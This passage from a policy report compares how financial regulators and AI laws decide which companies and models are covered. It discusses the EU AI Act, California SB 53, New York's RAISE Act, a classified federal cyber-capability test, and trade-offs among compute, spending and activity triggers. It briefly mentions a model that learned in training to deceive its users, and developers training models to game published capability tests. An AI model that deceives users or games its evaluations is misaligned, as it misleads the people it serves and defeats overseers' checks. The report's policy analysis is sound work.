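A restructuring lowers risk if the harm that justified oversight has become smaller or less likely, even after counting the businesses the company sold or moved. It is merely formal if only the owner's name or legal status has changed, and the same activities continue with the same funding and the same people depending on them. A regime should reward a real reduction in risk with lighter duties or release. Formal changes should not affect who is covered unless, as with Zions, the old rule covered a company for no good reason.

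In many cases, a company's estimated risk will fall partly because the company changed and partly because the regulator changed its methods, so regulators should separate the two effects. Suppose a regulator first estimates that customers could withdraw $100 billion in a crisis. The company sells some policies, and the same method now gives $60 billion. The regulator then adopts milder assumptions about how customers behave, and the estimate falls to $30 billion. The sale accounts for $40 billion of the reduction, and the new assumptions account for the other $30 billion. If FSOC had published such a breakdown for Prudential, it would probably have shown that most of any reduction came from the assumptions.

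To make this comparison, a regulator would need:

- **The original reasons for designation,** in enough detail to recalculate each risk with current figures.
- **Figures for the whole group before and after,** including the parent and affiliates. Averages over several months are better than a single date, because banks have learned to shrink for the end of the year.
- **A record of where each business went,** who funds it now, and who supervises it.
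- **Remaining ties to the seller,** such as guarantees, credit lines, shared staff and rights to buy the business back.
- **The cost of reversing the change.** GE Capital could not easily have rebuilt Synchrony, while a company can reverse a change of charter or ownership more cheaply if the law allows it.

AI developers would be harder to judge on the third point. A developer can transfer a model to another company and keep a copy of the weights, which GE Capital could not do with a loan it sold. A regulator would have to ask who still has access to the model as well as who owns it.

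The company holds most of this evidence, so it should have to prove its case, and oversight should continue until it does. The regulator should then publish the result, leaving out only what is truly confidential. The same should apply to any restructuring during FSOC's proposed 180-day period.

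## How AI rules now decide which developers and models are covered

Under most AI laws now in force, developers work out whether they have heavier duties by comparing their training compute, and in some places their revenue, with cut-offs in the law. This requires no council vote or hearing. But governments have also begun to single out particular models and services, sometimes under unpublished criteria.

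### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on companies that provide models with "systemic risk." The European Commission's (2025) guidelines describe such risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of significantly affecting the EU market. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

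Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 27, 2026), a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities." The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also place a model in the category by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to report themselves within two weeks of when a model meets the test or when they learn that it will. Developers usually plan their compute before training starts, so a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model it has not finished.

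The provider can argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally," presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument has to be about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly to generate video, could try to show that the model is poor at writing code and at chemistry. Pointing out that it had few customers would do little to help. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

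The right to rebut is weaker in practice than it looks. The company bears the burden of proof, as ByteDance did under the Digital Markets Act, but ByteDance could cite figures for a service that people already used. An AI provider may have only forecasts and an earlier model's test scores, and a careful regulator should hesitate to exempt a model on that evidence. Article 52 ties the provider's argument to its notification and does not expressly allow another attempt once the finished model can be tested.

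### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It can also designate a model that the provider should have reported but did not. When it considers a model's capabilities or impact, it must take into account seven criteria, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. They cover:

- **Scale:** the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute used or a substitute such as the cost of training
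- **Capability:** the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results on tests, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- **Reach:** its impact on the EU market and its number of registered end users

The Commission presumes that a model has a high market impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Market impact is only one of the seven criteria for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, so a popular model does not automatically qualify.

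The list is broader than a compute threshold because it covers dependence risk as well as capability risk. The Commission could use it to designate a small, cheap model that thousands of companies had built into their products. It is also as vague as FSOC's list of considerations, since it doesn't assign weights to its criteria. The number of business users is a rough measure of dependence, because a company that tried the model once counts the same as one that uses it to run a warehouse.

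A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has detailed new reasons, and again six months after a refusal, but the Commission does not have to agree. FSOC must review each designation every year, whether or not the company asks. The provider may also have replaced the model before the six months are up.

Only models that the Commission has designated by decision can lose their status this way. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that entered the category because of its compute. Such a model could fall far behind the frontier and still keep its status as long as the threshold stayed the same.

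The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), named no designated model and mentioned no successful rebuttal. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, so it had had little chance to send an alert by then. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out confidential business information. This list is an especially useful check when providers report themselves.

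### A threshold from 2023

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and governments have been arguing over it for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. It had not changed by late July.

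The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The harder problem is deciding what the threshold is for. If it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it should rise as developers use more compute. But a threshold meant to mark a dangerous level of capability should not rise just because more models reach that level, since a model that can help someone attack a hospital is no safer when 50 others can do the same. That threshold should probably fall, because better training methods produce the same capability with less compute.

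Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the "state of the art," which favors raising it. A higher threshold would exempt the providers of many unremarkable models from costly duties, but it would also exempt those of some older models that can still cause harm. The Commission could designate those older models individually, so raising the threshold is safer in the EU than it would be where the threshold is the only test.

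### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU has also designated an AI product under a law written for online platforms. On August 31, 2026, the Commission named ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the act's threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

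This designation applies to the ChatGPT service, so it does not cover a company that buys access to the underlying model for its own software. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the designation puts the chatbot under the act's strictest duties, and expect much about its effect to stay unclear until the Commission has supervised the service for some months. It is still unclear how duties written for search engines fit a product that answers some questions by searching the web and others from what the model learned in training.

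User numbers are a poor measure of what one skilled attacker could do with a model, so the platform law cannot replace the AI Act's test. But the platform law is clearer about when a designation ends, because the Commission must end it if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

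New York adopted nearly the same test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to replace the spending test with California's revenue test. The law takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
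|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Model | Developer | Developer |
| Cut-off | 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million in revenue for heavier duties |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish facts about new models and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents |
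| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to update | Commission can change the line | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2027 | Legislature sets the line; a new office in the state's financial regulator can issue rules |

Illinois enacted a third law, S.B. 315, in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as based on the other two. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

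Each developer determines for itself whether SB 53 covers it, without an official deciding in advance, and the attorney general can sue developers that break the rules. This costs the state very little. But developers often keep their training compute confidential, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notification requirement. If a developer wrongly concluded that it was below the threshold, the state might find out only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

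California also cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a developer above it has no right to show that its model is harmless. A developer whose revenue drops below $500 million automatically loses the heavier duties the next year, but it remains a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model.

Under the revenue test, a new laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model as capable as any in the world, yet avoid the safety framework requirement because it had almost no sales. It would also avoid SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large developers. Revenue indicates fairly well which companies can afford lawyers and have many customers, but it is a poor guide to capability risk. New York's original spending test would have covered this laboratory.

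These crude lines are easier to accept because the rules mostly require companies to disclose information. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and lists which companies to cover among the choices California makes as it implements the law. If a state later wanted to stop a company from releasing a model, it would need a more accurate test and a way for the company to contest the result.

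How long the state tests will last is also uncertain. KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws, although they could become a national standard in practice if Congress passes no AI law.

### Federal coverage by classified test

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, covers models based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than on compute or revenue. Agencies are to build a classified test of that ability, and a model that meets the standard becomes a "covered frontier model." The order does not define that term publicly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they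 release it to their first "trusted partners," such as critical infrastructure companies. The order also has no public criteria for choosing those partners.

The advantage of a capability test over a compute threshold is that the NSA can measure the danger directly, so a model isn't exempt just because it was trained with little compute. But the test covers only cyber capability, so it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at helping someone make a pathogen.

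Participation is formally voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the order relies on no statute and argues that the administration could not lawfully require licenses without one.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used a statute meant for a different purpose to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. A ban on foreign users is hard to apply to a product that anyone can reach online, and the public lost access to the models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that they returned on July 1.

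Next, on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly.

### License or request?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and Lawfare reaches the same conclusion. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the president, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of public rules.

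Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI waited for government approval before its own launch, though it had no legal duty to do so. The Center infers that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI described its cooperation as part of its ongoing work with the government, and one delayed launch is weak evidence of a system. The better evidence is that the government can repeat the threat. If a developer refuses a request, the Commerce Department can use export controls, and the developer cannot know beforehand what would make it do so.

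The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Keeping part of it secret is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the government most. Secret criteria are also hard to game, because a developer that doesn't know a threshold can't deliberately stay just below it the way banks do with the published Basel thresholds.

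But the same developer cannot plan around the line even when its reasons are honest. It may spend heavily on training without knowing whether it can sell the model on time. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Uncertainty makes that harm worse than a known delay would.

Unpublished criteria also make a decision hard to challenge. MetLife won largely because FSOC had departed from its own published guidance, and an AI developer cannot make that argument about criteria nobody outside the government has seen. Export control decisions are even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the kind of court review MetLife used. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but those are much harder to win than a claim that the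 agency reasoned poorly.

Competitors and the public cannot check for favoritism either. The Center imagines a president who approves one company's model and holds back a rival's, or gives one political party early access before an election. It has no evidence that either has happened, but when the criteria are secret, even an honest government could not easily prove that it had shown no favoritism.

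As a partial remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers check the classified assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. The checks would add time and expense, but they would catch some technical errors without revealing the tests. They would do less for a developer that disagreed with the result, because the proposal does not add a way to appeal.

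The government could disclose more without publishing any test questions. It could say which kinds of capability count, how long a review may last, who signs the decision and how a developer can ask for reconsideration. The public currently knows that the NSA director decides, but not what evidence is enough or how a model can be removed from coverage.

### Tests in the federal proposals

The leading developers have proposed their own plans for a federal law, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* contains one of the more precise coverage tests. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The spending test is better suited than California's revenue test to covering a well-funded laboratory with nothing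 to sell. It also lets a developer that stops training large models leave coverage, because its spending eventually falls below $100 million a year.

ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 also starts at 10^26 FLOP, but Congress would have to approve any new definition. This requirement would protect developers from a regulator that kept expanding its reach, but it would also leave the old threshold in force until Congress acted.

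ARI's duties apply to models that developers use internally as well as those they release. ARI points to evidence that models can reach dangerous capabilities before any customer has access to them. A test based on the number of users, like the one in the Digital Services Act, would miss such models.

Its emergency power is more carefully limited than current federal practice. Named senior officials could halt the development or use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order, which would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The Center for American Progress also wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override the decision.

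Seventy-two hours is very little time to gather evidence about a model that only its developer fully understands. ARI partly addresses this by having government examiners inspect each covered developer from the start, so officials would already know something about the company when an emergency began.

Three invented developers show how far apart the tests are. Assume that each sells in Europe and does business in California.

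| | Mid-size developer | Well-funded laboratory | Efficient rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Annual revenue | $80 million | $20 million | $3 billion |
| Annual training spending | $40 million | $900 million | $200 million |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Only if the Commission designates the model |
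| California SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| ARI's proposal | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The efficient rival is the hardest case. It could have more customers than the other two combined and, with good enough training methods, an equally capable model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that compute should serve only as a screen, alongside capability tests, measures of reach and a power to update the criteria. Of the public tests in the table, only the EU's would let an official assess this company and decide to list it. The NSA's classified test might also catch the company if it had agreed to take part and its model was good at hacking.

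## Whether to label the company, the model or the activity

Most AI laws don't cover the efficient rival because they start from the compute used to train a single model. Lawmakers could instead start from the company that builds the models, or from what people do with them. Financial regulators have argued over a similar choice since the 2008 crisis.

### The case for regulating activities

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) classifies a rule by what regulators consider when they set its limits. For an activity rule, regulators consider only the activity. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house is an activity rule, because the lender's other business doesn't affect the cap. A bank's capital requirement is an entity rule, because it compares the bank's capital with the assets across its whole business.

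In its 2026 Federal Register proposal, FSOC says it would start with activities because it can then deal with a risk across the whole financial system, avoid distorting competition, and use the expertise of regulators who already know the market.

The point about system-wide risk is the most convincing. Before 2008, many fairly small mortgage lenders made the same kinds of bad loans. Designating the largest companies would have missed most of these lenders, while a minimum standard for mortgages would have applied to all of them.

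The argument about competition is weaker. Borio and his co-authors point out that a rule meant to protect the whole system should be stricter for a company with a larger share of a risky activity, because its failure would hurt more people. Good activity rules can therefore put large companies at a disadvantage too.

### Why activity rules are not enough

Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, argue that regulators need both entity-based and activity-based approaches. Their main example is AIG. In 2008 its derivatives customers demanded more and more cash as security, while the companies that had borrowed its securities returned them and wanted their cash back. Different subsidiaries ran the two businesses. Regulators applying separate rules to each business might have found both safe without checking whether AIG could meet both demands at once.

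Activities are also hard to list in advance. Companies can structure short-term borrowing in almost endless ways and have good reason to find one that regulators have not noticed. The IMF (2014) uses a grid of companies and activities to show how risk can escape both rules that cover types of company and rules that cover activities. Lending can move to investment funds if regulators cover only banks, and companies can move into some other risky business if regulators cover only lending.

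The other problem is legal authority, because FSOC can designate a company but can only recommend that other agencies regulate an activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, FSOC had made such a recommendation only once, in 2012, when it urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reform money market funds. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner warned the SEC that FSOC might otherwise consider designating some asset managers. The SEC adopted reforms in 2014, but Kress and colleagues note that these were weaker than FSOC had proposed. They write that FSOC would become a "glorified think tank" without a believable threat of designation.

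This is a strong argument against relying on activities alone in the United States, where many agencies share financial regulation. Kress and colleagues accept that it would be weaker in a country with a single financial stability regulator. They are less convincing when they say that regulators can identify dangerous companies fairly easily, because they also argue that nobody can forecast which company will set off a crisis. FSOC's own insurance expert disagreed with two of its four designations. Kress and colleagues answer that a roughly accurate list is enough to discourage companies from taking big risks.

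### The argument against compute

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan apply the entity-based approach to AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers, whatever the properties of their individual models, but they don't want this to be the only kind of AI regulation. Ball joined the White House science office soon afterward.

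California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, relied on a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. It does better when it spends longer on a problem, but this takes more inference compute (the operations used to run a model after training), which a training threshold doesn't count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and math but was almost certainly below the threshold.

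Training compute has also become harder to define. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds, about 99 percent of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers thought later stages of training used 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a law would have to settle:

- If one model writes training data for another, does the compute used to write it count?
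- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover new models built with that design, even if they need little compute?

Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but states might answer them differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever interpretation kept them below the threshold.

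A law could use dangerous capabilities instead of compute to decide which models it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities. This is a serious problem when developers test their own models. It matters less when the government runs the tests, as the National Security Agency does under the June executive order, but officials still need access to the model.

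### The burden of rules on use

Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally doubtful about regulating uses. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that aimed to prevent discrimination by AI. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that the bill, read literally, might have required an employer to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

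They also point out that a user can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people. The user probably couldn't detect the problem, and might be the person the model deceives.

These are good objections to broad rules on use, but HB 1709 was unusually easy to criticize. A rule that a water utility must be able to run its pumps without AI would affect far fewer companies and would directly address dependence risk.

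### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced AI models on large, varied datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks with abilities comparable to or better than a typical person's. They offer the wording and the figure only as an illustration. A law could use a different amount, or count only spending on compute.

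Supporters of a company-based trigger expect it to need fewer updates because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. It would also leave out small startups and save regulators' limited time for the companies at the frontier.

A company trigger also makes it less important to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new one is likely to cause disputes over which models count as new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report between those intervals if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

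Regulators could also look at risks inside the company that do not come from any one model. A thief might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, one that can carry out complex tasks on its own but has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that has some. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, much like AIG's derivatives and securities lending.

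Ball had argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that developers will try to reduce compute even without regulation, because it is a cost. The same is true of research spending, but when a developer finds a cheaper way to train a model, competition pushes it to spend the savings on a better model. A company's yearly budget is therefore likely to be a steadier measure than the compute used to train one model.

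### What a spending trigger would miss

The three invented developers from the previous section show the limits of a $1 billion trigger. The well-funded laboratory spends $900 million a year on training, so salaries and other research costs would probably bring its total above the trigger. The efficient rival spends $200 million on training and would again avoid designation unless it spent another $800 million on other AI research.

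New companies are a smaller problem because the sample law also counts planned spending. It could cover a startup in its first year that had not yet trained a model. But planned spending is harder to prove than past spending, and a startup that needed only $300 million to build a dangerous model would never reach the threshold.

The trigger would do little about companies that modify models whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further for particular tasks) or reuse parts of existing models. These methods can be cheap, so the developer might also stay below a spending threshold.

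A company trigger can also cover too much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor from outside experts, called general thresholds for developers "generally undesirable" in current conditions, partly because they might cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version mostly avoids this by counting only research on general-purpose AI models. It would exempt a carmaker that spent $1 billion on driverless cars, but it would still cover a rich company that spent the same amount on mediocre chatbots, even if that company's models were far less dangerous than the efficient rival's.

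Measuring in dollars also raises accounting questions. A company might use the same data center for research and for serving customers, or employ engineers who do both. Auditors are used to dividing costs like these, which gives dollars an advantage over compute, but the company would still have some room to choose the split it preferred.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a few companies built such models, a separate law could cover those companies. If the models spread widely, governments might consider strict limits on possessing or using them, but these could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the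 most advanced systems would pose distinct risks. That is probably right, but it means a spending trigger leaves much of the capability risk to other laws.

### Does compute still track capability?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as the most suitable metric for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely. Data center operators may be able to check a developer's compute figure. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a compute threshold also spares most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and they conduct them only once or twice a year.

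But compute can be a poor guide to which of two advanced models is more capable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to create R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on math and coding tests.

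The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training, and expected total compute to rise again with future models.

Compute still matters despite these cases, and developers keep buying more of it because it helps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach a threshold set ten times above the current largest in about 20 months. Compute can distinguish a frontier training run from most small projects, but it is unreliable for comparing leading models or identifying cheap ones that build on earlier work.

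Some of the counting problems can be fixed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the compute used for "teacher" models, whose outputs help train smaller ones, and for discarded versions. If a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and then used that model to teach a small one, the small model would also count as above a 10^26 threshold. This works well when one company owns both models, but a company that trained its model on a rival's outputs might not know how much compute the rival used.

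Inference is harder to include. *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that none of the regimes it compared imposed duties based on inference compute. A law could set a limit for each answer, but customers could stay under it by running a model many times or running several copies together. Counting all use over a year would mostly measure popularity. *Beyond Training* therefore treats training thresholds as a useful way to find models to examine further, and looks for other ways to govern them after training.

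*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI more directly, by performance, as any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition would cover the efficient rival, and the standard would rise automatically as models improved. But nobody can apply it before a model exists, and it would drop older models that were still dangerous.

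### How far the financial debate applies to AI

Regulating AI uses is much like regulating financial activities, because the rules apply to a practice wherever it occurs. Regulating developers resembles supervising a designated financial company, while regulating models is closer to regulating individual financial products. The argument about combinations of businesses applies well to AI, since a developer's models, staff and security arrangements affect one another.

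Financial regulators can set capital requirements, but AI regulators have nothing comparable. A bank with enough capital can absorb a loss from mortgages, derivatives or something nobody had thought of. A developer with plenty of money can pay compensation, but the money does not make its model less useful to an attacker. Company-wide AI rules therefore depend more on testing, security and good management, which are harder for a regulator to measure than capital.

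A dangerous model can also remain in use after its developer is no longer involved. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, supervising the company will not bring back the copies. Rules for the people who use those copies may help but are hard to enforce against criminals.

The best target for regulation also depends on the source of a shared risk. Supervising the largest lender would have done little about the risk from the many small mortgage lenders. If thousands of businesses use the same AI model, a regulator could prevent some shared failures by supervising its developer. But if they use different models and all give AI agents too much control, a rule on that practice would work better.

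### Combining the triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider laws under which training one model above a compute or cost threshold triggers duties for the whole company. The developer would have to manage all its risky activities, including those unrelated to that model. California and New York now take roughly this approach. It still has the problems of counting compute, but a regulator that has found one qualifying model can also examine the developer's other activities.

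A law could also cover only developers that meet both a compute test and a spending test, as ARI's proposal does. This would exclude more harmless companies but make it easier for a dangerous one to avoid coverage. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover more developers, including one that spent heavily on research but kept each training run below the compute threshold.

Another option is to use a company's spending to decide whether it is covered, and each model's properties to decide which tests that model needs. For example, a developer that spends $2 billion a year on AI research would have to protect its training methods, guard against sabotage and report regularly on its work. If it planned an unusually large training run, it would also have to test the model for dangerous capabilities at set points during training. If a much smaller model did well on an early hacking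 test, that model would need a full cybersecurity evaluation.

An outdated compute threshold would do less damage under this design. A covered developer whose model fell below the threshold might avoid one test, but it would still have to report major new capabilities and keep its systems secure. It would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, because the law would cover the company whatever it found. Some incentive to avoid looking would remain, since a bad result could still delay a release.

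The efficient rival would need separate treatment because it spends too little to fall under the law. The law could let an official designate it based on evidence of what its model can do, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The regulator would also need a way to find such a company, since a developer outside the law would have no duty to report to it.

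## Scoring AI developers for systemic importance

A regulator that can designate AI developers has to decide which ones to look at first. It could rank them by a score, as bank supervisors do. The financial criteria have rough equivalents in AI, but private companies hold most of the data needed to measure them.

| Criterion | What a regulator could measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of business use, by customers, spending or tokens | Developers, cloud companies and payment companies |
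| Interconnectedness | Critical operators that rely on one developer, directly or through other suppliers | The operators and, for EU banks, financial supervisors |
| Substitutability | Time needed to restore a function with another model | Operators, if they have tried it |
| Complexity | Outside systems that the developer's models can change without a person's approval | Developers and their customers |
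| Existing oversight | Which models and services officials can already inspect | Regulators |

### Size and connections

Some of the best public figures on business use come from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent of the US businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI. Many businesses pay more than one developer, so a Basel-style formula would have to convert these rates into shares of a total. Among these three companies, Anthropic's share would be 49 percent, OpenAI's 44 percent and SpaceXAI's 7 percent.

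Those shares would be misleading because they leave out every other developer. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also warns that the Ramp figures miss free tools such as Google's Gemini and AI features inside other software. Google could therefore look much less important than it is.

The score also depends on whether it measures spending or tokens. About 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and Kharazian describes them as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A score based on spending would mostly reflect how much AI these companies buy. Price changes would also distort it, since the average price of a million tokens fell by 21 percent in one month. Tokens are a better measure of use, but a regulator would have to make developers report them.

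None of these figures shows whether anything important depends on the model. To find that out, a regulator would count the power companies, hospitals, banks and other critical operators that could not perform an essential function without a particular developer. No such public count exists for the United States. The EU could produce one for banks from its registers of technology contracts. A large customer can also collect this information from its contractors. When the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's models, it ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on them, according to Air Force Times (2026). A civilian regulator could ask critical operators for the same information before a dispute or an outage.

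### How hard is it to switch?

The payment data suggest that businesses can easily switch AI providers. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp's economist called the cost of moving between models "minimal". Because only 56.8 percent of businesses paid any AI provider, the October figures also imply that at least 28.6 percent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is half of the paying businesses. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian had earlier put the share paying both at 16 percent, up from 8 percent the year before.

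But a business with two subscriptions does not necessarily have a backup. Kharazian notes that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. If the engineers' model disappeared, they would have to move their tools and instructions to the other one and check that it did the work properly.

Real withdrawals give better evidence, although each has tested something slightly different. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that followed Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, though less experienced users improved. The ban was short, and programmers used AI far less then than they do now, so it is weak evidence about a withdrawal today.

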